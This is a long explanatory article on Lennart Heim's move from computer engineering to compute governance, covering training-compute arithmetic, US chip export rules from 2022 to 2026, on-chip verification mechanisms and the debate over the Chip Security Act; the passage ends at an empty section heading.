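# From hardware engineering to compute governance: Lennart Heim's career and the case for hardware expertise in AI policy

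## Heim's route from computer engineering to compute governance

Lennart Heim is an AI policy researcher who trained as a computer engineer. He built embedded systems, the small computers inside other machines, and by 2021 he was writing about how governments might manage AI by controlling computer hardware. He has since worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that developed in Oxford, at Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI development, and at RAND, a large American policy research institute. By his own account, almost nobody was publishing on the subject when he started, and he has urged other engineers to move into policy. His career is one example of how useful hardware knowledge can be in that field.

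### What compute is, and why it looks governable

"Compute" means the computing power used to develop and run AI systems, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. They rate a chip by how many FLOP it can perform per second. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can do at most about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so 1,000 such chips can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ in a month. Anyone who knows how many such chips a company has, and how long it ran them, can calculate the most training compute it could have used.

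Ordinary processors do this arithmetic too slowly for large models, so developers use AI chips, which are specialised for training and running AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for video games, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Compute governance uses access to compute, or information about how people use it, to pursue policy goals for AI. A government might ban exports of certain chips to a rival, as the United States has done with China, or require a developer to obtain a licence and adopt good safety practice before using a supercomputer. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call compute a key driver of AI progress and warn that governing it could also bring new risks to society.

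Chips are easier to control than the algorithms and data an AI project also needs, because they are physical objects that must be shipped and can be counted, while anyone with a copy of an algorithm or dataset can make another. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, add that several people cannot use one advanced chip at once and that the chips come from a small number of sources. Heim estimated in that interview, in June 2023, that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time, though the figure has probably risen since. Chips were also easy to buy at the time and nobody was tracking them, so the argument showed only that control was possible in principle.

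### An engineer's training

Heim studied computer engineering at RWTH Aachen in Germany and ETH Zürich in Switzerland. The subject lies between electronics and software. Students learn how a program becomes instructions, how a chip carries them out, and what slows each step down. In his early projects, Heim worked on wireless and embedded systems, put machine-learning models onto devices with very little memory and power, and measured the stray radio emissions of 5G equipment. He also started a particulate-sensor company with friends, but it failed.

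None of this involved designing the large AI chips he later wrote about, and Heim has not claimed otherwise. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had studied computer engineering "a bit" and had some idea of how the stack works, from the silicon up to the software. The knowledge he brought to policy was broad and fairly general, which matters for the case for hardware expertise in AI policy.

He also said that he had been "just this tech guy", with little exposure to policy apart from an attempt to get involved in politics. This may understate his preparation. The OECD lists Heim as a member of its expert group on AI compute and climate, and its page *Lennart Heim* mentions earlier work in think tanks and NGOs on threats from emerging technologies. The page doesn't say when he did that work, but it was written during his first period with GovAI, so at least some of the work came before he was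 an established compute researcher.

### Finding the subject

Explaining his career change in 2023, Heim said he had come to think that AI was a big deal but at first could not see how to contribute. The technical work looked hard, and the obvious use for a hardware engineer was to build better AI chips. That seemed bad to him, presumably because better chips would speed up AI development for everybody, careful or not, so he dropped the idea of contributing.

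Heim later noticed how important compute was as an input to AI systems, and thought that understanding it might help people see where AI was going. He searched the web for "AI and compute" and found little. Then OpenAI published a blog post on the subject, which included a line that rose exponentially, and Heim thought somebody ought to be working on this. At first he assumed he must be mistaken, because smart people would already have covered anything so important. When he asked them why nobody was working on compute, they asked whether he would like to.

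In the autumn of 2021, Heim published a four-part series, *Transformative AI and Compute*, subtitled "A holistic approach", on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a discussion site for a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. "Transformative AI" is the movement's usual term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The third part, *Compute governance and conclusions* (Heim, 2021), published on 14 October, addressed policy. The series treated the governance of compute as a branch of the study of compute, and Heim's later research roughly followed the same structure. He continued to measure how much compute AI developers use, partly with Epoch AI, while working out what a government could do with the information.

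### Was compute really neglected?

AI governance was too small a field to support Heim's first inference, that an important subject would already have its experts. Wiblin pointed out that a couple of years before the interview, dozens of people at best were concerned with AI governance from a long-term point of view. If there were thirty of them, and one person in a hundred in such circles knew computer hardware (a figure chosen purely for illustration), the chance that none of the thirty did would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. The lack of attention to compute was therefore weak evidence that compute did not matter. Even someone who knew hardware would also have needed the energy to start a research programme that had no name yet.

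People had noticed the importance of compute without doing much about it. Wiblin recalled hearing six or eight years earlier that compute would be a massive deal, and he responded by buying Nvidia shares. He suggested that those who saw it coming were mostly closer to algorithms than to chips and lacked the expertise to act. Heim noted that OpenAI had openly embraced the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems become more capable as developers train larger ones with more data and compute. He argued that anyone who expected OpenAI to matter should therefore have expected compute to matter too, and should have worked out compute governance at the same time. He blamed a lack of talent and expertise.

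Only after he had started did Heim discover another explanation for the apparent neglect of compute. Other people had looked into it, but none had finished a project. Some got stuck, while others went into government, worked on the problem there and stopped discussing it with outsiders, especially when the topic was sensitive. Wiblin thought somebody in national security had probably begun thinking about the American restrictions on chip exports many years before they appeared. If so, compute was less neglected than the public work suggested.

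What Heim added depends on which explanation is right. If nobody understood the hardware, his engineering knowledge was scarce. If some people understood it but could not publish, it was rarer to find someone who understood it and stayed outside government long enough to write it down. His account supports both explanations and gives no way to decide between them. It is also his own recollection, given after the export restrictions had made his subject fashionable, on a podcast whose makers hope to move listeners into this kind of work. The part about the unfinished projects seems the most trustworthy, since it makes him look less like a lone discoverer.

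### GovAI, and the need for somewhere to work

Heim had a subject but no obvious place to work on it. He told Wiblin that compute governance did not really fit into academia; international relations scholars found him too technical, and technical people found him too political. No mainstream think tank had tried to treat it as a field. He felt lucky to be at GovAI, where he could work on compute full time and try to expand the field.

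This problem with academic departments also helps explain the unfinished projects. An engineer who gets interested in export rules needs a salary, colleagues who know some law, and readers who can judge the work. Without these, the engineer will probably do one of the things Heim described, which are to give up or to take a government job and go quiet. At GovAI, Heim belonged to a policy team that dealt with current questions while other colleagues looked further ahead. He said much of his work there was translation. He talked to the specialists, thought about what their knowledge meant for governance, and took the result to policy people.

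He joined GovAI as a research affiliate and became a research fellow, leading its work on compute governance. The publications on GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page show roughly how his interest in 2021 became a research agenda. Several respond to government plans to spend money on compute. The United States was designing a National AI Research Resource to supply researchers with computing power and data, and Heim argued that it should also give them access to pre-trained models. When Britain published its Future of Compute Review, the GovAI response called it a missed opportunity because the review did not address how to ensure that people used the compute responsibly.

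Other papers proposed new duties for compute providers, the companies that rent out chips in data centres. One would have the American government require them to run know-your-customer checks, much as banks do. Another would give them a larger role in regulation, in which they would have to protect AI systems and keep records that officials could use. The most ambitious project was the full report behind *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a long study of a subject on which Heim had earlier found almost nothing to read. He and his colleagues worked on it as part of a group of nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry.

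### RAND, and the present position

Heim's move to RAND is hard to date exactly. The *Lennart Heim* page on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, still lists him as a research fellow at GovAI, and the file name of its portrait contains the date 28 March 2024. The *Lennart Heim* page of CPDP, a data protection conference in Brussels, lists him as a researcher at RAND in Washington but gives no date. It also places him on a panel about the role of FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. If the Lawfare biography was current when the portrait went up, he changed jobs after late March 2024, and he was at RAND by August 2025.

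At RAND he was an associate information scientist and led compute research in the Technology and Security Policy Center. He was also a professor of policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, where he taught a class on AI governance. He kept his earlier ties to GovAI, as an adjunct fellow, and to Epoch AI, as a strategy specialist. In 2023 he had complained that no mainstream think tank treated compute as a field, but within little more than two years he was working on it at one of the best-known think tanks in the world.

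Heim most likely left RAND between August 2025 and early 2026 and now works on his own, though no clear first-hand statement from him or RAND confirms this. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, introduced him as "Lennart Heim at RAND" on 13 August 2025, in an episode titled *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart* (Schneider, 2025). In early 2026 The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy, called him "an independent AI policy analyst". Just Security's *Lennart Heim* page still lists his posts at RAND and Pardee RAND, as does GovAI. But The Wire China's own *Lennart Heim* page lists them too, which suggests that editors seldom update these biographies.

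Heim's work seems to have changed little. The Wire China had asked him about a smuggling ring that, according to American prosecutors, used a shell company in Houston to buy Nvidia chips to send to China. The ring sought roughly 7,000 chips, worth about $160 million. Heim thought such schemes were unlikely to supply the clusters of a hundred thousand or even a million GPUs that the most advanced AI development needs. He said quantities like these could still be going to research institutions, or to military users who generally run simulations on smaller clusters.

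## Measuring training compute and setting limits for exported chips

To judge whether schemes like the one in Houston could supply the most advanced AI development, Heim needed to know roughly what 7,000 chips can do. Officials who write export rules need similar arithmetic, because they have to decide which chips to restrict based on a list of technical specifications.

### Estimating training compute

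Engineers can estimate the training compute of a model by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run actually achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The A100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2020, has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s according to Nvidia's datasheet. If a developer runs 1,000 of them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the result is:

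1,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP

If a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. The run above comes to about a tenth of that. To reach the threshold in 90 days, the developer would need roughly 10,300 A100s. The 7,000 chips in the Houston case, even if they were no faster than A100s, could reach it in a little over four months. They would be a serious amount of compute for one buyer, but only 7 per cent of a cluster of 100,000 such chips.

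It is easy to put the wrong number into the formula. Nvidia lists several peak speeds for the A100, depending on how many bits represent each number. The speed is 19.5 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion for 16-bit, which is the relevant figure for most AI training on this chip. An official who used the 32-bit figure would underestimate the run's compute by a factor of sixteen. Nvidia also lists a 16-bit speed of 624 trillion, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros that fall in a suitable pattern ("sparsity"). Utilisation is harder to find out, since the developer may be the only one who knows it. The example gives 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.2 × 10²⁴ at 50 per cent.

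Companies that rent out chips already have two of the four numbers, because they bill for chips and hours. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that this could support a training-compute limit, with officials checking on anybody who wanted, say, 5,000 chips for six months. He named no type of chip and no limit in FLOP. With A100s at 40 per cent utilisation, his example comes to about 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the figure the EU later adopted. He also pointed out that the company can't tell from the bill what the customer did. The same chips and hours could have trained one large model or ten small ones, or run a finished model for its users. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the compute used to train the largest model, and is useful mainly for ruling out customers who could not have exceeded the limit.

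An engineer can estimate whether a training run crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawyers have to decide whether failed runs and later fine-tuning should count towards the total, and the threshold is based on a guess about which models are dangerous.

### How fast the numbers grow

Anyone setting a fixed limit also has to account for growth in compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which Heim co-wrote with Jaime Sevilla and others, estimated training compute for 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. Where a developer had published enough about a model's design, the team counted the arithmetic operations that training required. Otherwise, they estimated compute from the hardware and the training time, as in the example above.

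They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times more compute than others of their time. Compute for this group doubled about every ten months. The paper's split into eras depends on which systems count as milestones, but the six-month figure has held up fairly well. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, which means it was doubling every five to six months.

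If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer whose latest model took 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP would pass the EU threshold in about 20 months. A limit aimed at a handful of companies will soon cover many more unless someone revises it. Heim pointed out in 2023 that export limits on chips have a similar problem, because a limit that spared consumer products then could cover a MacBook five years later.

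### The October 2022 rule

The United States wanted to slow China's development of AI for military use and surveillance without stopping the trade in ordinary electronics, so it had to decide where to set the limit on chip specifications. Heim described the problem to Wiblin and Harris as a series of steps. You start with the specifications, work out how much they slow down training, ask how bad that is and how it will change, and only then ask whether China will lead the world in AI.

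The difficulty is that the worry is about supercomputers, while the goods that cross borders are mostly chips, which a buyer can connect together. A limit on speed alone would have hit fast gaming GPUs as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which this part of the US Commerce Department released on 7 October of that year, therefore used two tests. It required a licence for exports to China of a chip that met both:

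- a processing score of 4,800 or more, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation;
- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting data in both directions and over all the chip's connections except those to its memory.

The second test was meant to identify data-centre chips, which have to exchange data quickly when thousands of them train one model. Officials would refuse most licence applications by default.

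The A100 met both tests. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and the 8-bit figure gives the same result (624 × 8). NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips, runs at 600 GB/s on the A100, exactly the limit.

Nvidia responded with the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the data-centre version with the same 312 trillion FLOP/s as the A100, and so the same score of 4,992, but with an NVLink speed of 400 GB/s. The rule also counts each chip's standard PCIe connection, which adds 64 GB/s and brings the totals to 664 GB/s for the A100 and 464 GB/s for the A800. This doesn't change which chip the limit covers. Nvidia had changed one specification that mattered to the rule, and the A800 needed no licence under the chip limit.

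Slower links between chips leave them waiting longer, which lowers utilisation in the training formula but doesn't change peak speed. In June 2023 Heim estimated the penalty at about 10 per cent, or 30 per cent "if you're really lucky", meaning lucky for the United States. If the penalty is extra time, the 90-day run would take 99 to 117 days. He thought a Chinese developer who believed in AI would accept that. He wanted the United States to restrict more chips and perhaps lower the bandwidth limit until the penalty was tenfold or more. A tenfold penalty would turn 90 days into about two and a half years.

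He didn't explain how he derived the 10 to 30 per cent, and the true figure must vary with the model and with how engineers divide the work between chips. Still, his main objection doesn't depend on that figure. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could have increased the speed of its chips for China without limit, as long as it kept the links below 600 GB/s.

### The October 2023 rule

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reached much the same conclusion, that chips outside the limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The Bureau attributed this conclusion to open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence. Heim had described the problem publicly four months earlier, but that does not mean the Bureau's solution came from him, and it differed from the one he had suggested. The new rule dropped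 interconnect bandwidth as a test, as the National Law Review notes.

In its place came "total processing performance", or TPP, which is close to the old score, and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The strictest limit covers data-centre chips with either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

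The A800 fails to escape the first test, since slowing its links does nothing to its TPP.

| | A100 | A800 | Limit in 2022 | Limit in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 312 | | |
| Processing score or TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| NVLink speed (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 600, all links | none |
| Licence for China under 2022 limits | yes | no | | |
| Licence for China under 2023 limits | yes | yes | | |

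The performance density limit prevents manufacturers from avoiding the TPP threshold by splitting up a chip, which Nvidia had not yet needed to do. Suppose a manufacturer splits a chip with a TPP of 4,992 into three smaller chips of 1,664 each. All three fall below 4,800, and a buyer could purchase three times as many. But each has a third of the area as well as a third of the performance, so the density is unchanged, and if the original was dense enough, the rule covers all three. Adding cheap, older silicon to the package would not lower the density, because the rule counts only the area of logic made with modern, non-planar transistors. Splitting the chip into four would work, since 1,248 is below 1,600, but the buyer would then have four times as many chips to connect.

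The rule also settled which bit length to use when calculating a chip's score. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. The 2022 text used the bit length of the longest input or output, which on a literal reading could double the A100's score, although the rule's own worked example implied the lower figure. Companies complained that the score could be calculated in several ways. The 2023 text counts only the inputs to the multiplication. It kept an earlier instruction to ignore sparsity. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 lists 623.8 trillion FLOP/s, which is almost certainly a sparse figure, so multiplying it by 16 would give twice the correct score.

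The rule addresses Heim's worry about gaming GPUs and laptops with a test that is partly legal. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed" for data centres. Officials cannot measure what a company markets a chip for, so they have to look at its brochures and customers. For somewhat weaker data-centre chips, and for consumer chips above 4,800, the Bureau created a procedure in which the exporter notifies it and waits 25 days for an objection.

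Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with less processing power. Adjusting the rule again could not settle whether America should sell the chip, which was the subject of the podcast Heim joined in August 2025.

### From chips to data centres

A company can train a model on chips that it does not own and that are in another country. By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to more countries and asked cloud companies how they might check their customers, but did not yet limit remote access itself.

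In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security attempted much broader controls with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, with different rules for different groups of countries, and controlled the weights of certain advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training. Heim analysed it for RAND that month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, asking whether export controls could create an AI ecosystem led by the United States. Engineers can estimate how many chips a country would need for a large training run, but the answer to Heim's question depends much more on whether governments from Brazil to Malaysia would accept American conditions or look for other suppliers. Industry and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would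 not enforce the framework.

The replacement rule did not take effect until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) instead describes the restriction as applying to data centres located in the embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's more detailed reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the gap it was meant to close was in third countries.

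A TPP of 12,000,000 equals that of about 2,400 A100s, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the EU threshold. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough compute at one site to train a fairly large model slowly. It could also try to rent from several sites at once, but the rule adds together data centres that are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, which would probably include sites training one model together.

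Other parts of the rule depend on law and diplomacy. A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. Unless the customer is American, exporters must also obtain licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of resale. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia, according to a Korean news report, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

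The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency with the chip specialists, announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Heim's case for the controls, and the case against

Heim has supported the controls with reservations. In 2023 he told Wiblin and Harris that he felt more certain about restricting chipmaking machines than about restricting chips. Limits on chips would achieve little if China could produce its own, and he thought the machines would be very hard to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, and its customers depend on its engineers to keep them running. He called the case for restricting chips "more debatable" but was positive on balance, because the controls might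 dampen a race between the two countries. He would have preferred a treaty. He also said that he was no China expert and had come to the subject through chips.

He argued on technical grounds that effective export controls have a greater impact over time. If chips double in speed with each generation and China is stuck with the old ones, it needs two old chips to match one new chip after one generation, four after two, and sixteen after four. The largest clusters are also growing. The controls only have this effect if the limit covers the new chips, which it did not under the 2022 rule.

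By May 2025 Heim was putting less weight on who had the best model. In a RAND commentary, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere*, he expected Chinese models to match American ones, but argued that America's larger total stock of compute would still matter because companies need it to deploy AI at scale. This makes his position harder to refute with a single impressive Chinese model. It also makes a country's total compute the relevant measure.

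The strongest objection is that controls give China a reason to build that compute itself. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which gain revenue and experience that help them improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made a similar argument and wanted to keep China dependent on American chips. He had an obvious commercial interest, but the mechanism is still plausible.

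*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, models how many times larger America's installed compute would be than all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. With strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no more exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5 if it grows quickly. In a looser scenario, where Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 with slow Chinese growth or 3 with fast growth.

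For any given rate of Chinese growth, strict controls leave America further ahead, but the objection is that the rate depends on the controls. If strict controls cause fast growth and looser ones would have kept it slow, the comparison for 2030 is between 5 and 5, and by then the controls have gained America only a few years of larger lead. That would be the extreme case, since Beijing was pursuing self-reliance anyway and much of the growth would presumably happen under either policy. A few years could also matter a great deal to someone who expects AI to start improving itself soon. Chip engineers can help estimate how quickly Chinese factories could expand, but judging how much of the expansion is due to the controls mainly requires knowledge of Chinese industrial policy and how firms behave.

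## Security features in chips and the limits of governing compute

Export rules take effect when a company sends a chip abroad. After that, officials mostly rely on paperwork and occasional inspections, so a smuggler with a convincing shell company can get around even a well-chosen chip threshold. Engineers have therefore proposed building part of the enforcement into the chip. Heim helped develop this idea and has also put a lot of effort into explaining how it could fail.

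### What the chip would do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or of its firmware (the low-level software that controls it), that helps verify or enforce a rule about the chip's location or use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A chip could help prove its location, report on its use (for example, the size of a computation or the hours it took), or work only with a licence.

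Reports of how chips are used would fill a gap in inspection. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones.

Location is probably the easiest thing to check. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key unique to it, and the server times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 750 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network delays can also cause it. According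 to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such checks may not require new hardware, but it is unclear whether current chips can protect the key from someone with physical access.

### The RAND designs

In January 2024 RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) that Heim co-wrote. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that would "exempt" chips from the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked the public to suggest such solutions in its October 2023 rule. A chip with a suitable mechanism might be safe to sell to a customer who could not otherwise buy it.

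The paper examines two designs. One, called "fixed set", would restrict a GPU's network connections so that buyers could not combine many GPUs into a large cluster. If each set contained 256 A100s, a number chosen here for illustration, one set running at 40 per cent utilisation would need almost ten years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2022 limit on interconnect bandwidth was much weaker because it made large clusters slower but still allowed buyers to build them.

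The other design is "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a licence to operate. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Before export, the manufacturer equips the chip with firmware that keeps it disabled unless it has an unused licence.
2. The owner applies to a regulator for a licence. The regulator can ask for something first, such as a report of the chip's location or recent activity.
3. The regulator issues a digitally signed licence for a fixed running time or a fixed number of FLOP.
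4. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature, records the licence as used and starts work. The chip does not have to be online for this.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner obtains another licence.

Some of these details come from a separate design that Petrie (2024) describes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. A manufacturer could deliver it as a firmware update, provided the chip has three fairly common security features. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not approved, stop the owner from going back to an older version that lacks the licence check, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so that it can record which licences it has used.

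The regulator would also learn from the licences how much compute each owner has. A licence for 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP would run an A100 for about a month at 40 per cent utilisation, and a developer would need about 31,000 of them to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. As with a cloud company's bills, this gives only an upper bound.

Petrie thought existing chips could support the firmware version within a year. He acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it, but they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, rates such licences as very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state. That is a serious problem for export controls on China, where a buyer may well have state support. The paper suggests adding security cameras and other ways to detect tampering, but somebody would need permission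 to install and check them.

### Heim's warning about hardware

Heim told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that policymakers "just always love hardware" and assume it will work. He would ask them whether they had seen the state of cybersecurity. He accepted that hardware can be harder to tamper with than software, and that a rule built into Nvidia's chips would cover most AI compute. Apple already blocks iPhones from running any other operating system. But Apple took years to reach that level of security, and Heim guessed that somebody willing to spend $100 million could still buy a way to listen in on an iPhone.

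His best example was a feature that Nvidia added to some of its gaming GPUs. People were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which left too few for gamers, so Nvidia wrote firmware that detected mining from its pattern of memory use and slowed it down. This worked well for a while. Then Nvidia accidentally released firmware without the restriction, hackers stole some of its source code, and users eventually got around the limit.

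Heim took two lessons from this. First, Nvidia knew exactly which algorithm to look for, whereas AI training varies a great deal and developers could disguise it. Second, security is hard, and the consequences of failure depend on what the restriction was protecting. If the United States had sold China powerful chips because a mechanism limited their use, and China disabled that mechanism, China would have the full capability of chips it could not otherwise have bought. A mechanism that an attacker has to defeat separately on each chip is therefore much safer than one that fails everywhere at once.

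Heim recommended using proven security methods where possible. He thought the programmers' rule "never roll your own crypto" also applied to chip security. The rule means using established encryption software instead of writing your own, because amateurs make mistakes that only experts notice. He was also more enthusiastic about mechanisms that let a developer prove something than about mechanisms that slow a chip down. For example, a company might prove that it had trained only models below a certain size, without revealing its code. But it would also have to show that it had not used the rest of its chips for a secret training run, and Heim called that an open research question.

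Heim remained cautious in his later work. The RAND paper analyses the threats each mechanism might face, how attackers might compromise it, and possible protections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Heim co-wrote with Mauricio Baker and others, describes the security challenges of on-chip verification as "severe" and "unsolved". Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually can't fix hardware after it is made, so a serious flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. The work therefore treats security features in chips as one of several layers of verification, alongside measurements taken from outside the chip and checks involving staff.

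### Why the cloud is easier to govern

Many of these problems arise because the customer has the chip. Heim pointed out that most AI developers do not need to have the chips themselves, since they can use those in a cloud company's data centre from anywhere. Remote customers cannot physically tamper with the hardware, and when a rental ends, the company can reinstall the firmware and check that nothing has changed. The company can also cut off a customer's access at any time, which a government cannot do once a chip has left the country.

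Heim called such data centres possible "safe havens of AI compute". He suggested that officials keep a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and that the police have a direct line to cloud companies to get harmful AI systems shut down quickly. The most extreme version would be an international "compute bank", modelled on proposals for a nuclear fuel bank, which would own data centres and decide who could use them. He did not endorse this idea, and he warned that some of these measures could help build a surveillance state.

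The cloud is also a flawed control point because customers expect privacy. Netflix runs on Amazon's servers, even though Amazon has a competing video service, because it trusts Amazon not to look at its data. A cloud company may know little more than the customer's name and bill. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models, so they would have to report on themselves. Still, lawyers and auditors know these problems from banking, and they seem more manageable than defending a chip against the government of the country it is in. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses cloud companies as a control point in roughly this way.

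### The dispute in Washington

Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms accept much of this. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences that chip owners would have to renew periodically, much like product keys for commercial software. A regulator could withhold a licence if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a required inspection. CNAS wanted to apply this mainly to data-centre chips, and said manufacturers would first have to make the existing technology more secure. A second CNAS report, from December 2024, argued that without export controls, governments might need intrusive surveillance to prevent the misuse of AI, and that mechanisms in chips could offer a better trade-off. It recommended funding research on these mechanisms and rewarding companies through export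 licensing.

Congress has focused on where chips are located. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 defines these mechanisms more broadly than the name suggests. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), includes software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and even periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that were already feasible when the law was enacted. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that audits only work if they are unannounced, because owners could otherwise prepare for them.

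The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had earlier argued that "kill switches" and backdoors would give hackers a vulnerability to exploit and damage trust in American technology. It had some reason to worry about trust, since Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips.

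Nvidia may be less doubtful about feasibility in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical, but his account is plausible because timing a signed reply is simple engineering. His account does not show how well the check would withstand a determined smuggler.

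Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill. A month later, legislators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

Some location checks already exist. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden trackers in certain shipments of AI servers, and in December that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. The software could help honest companies keep track of their chips, but it was optional, so a smuggler could decline to install it.

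### How much time compute governance buys

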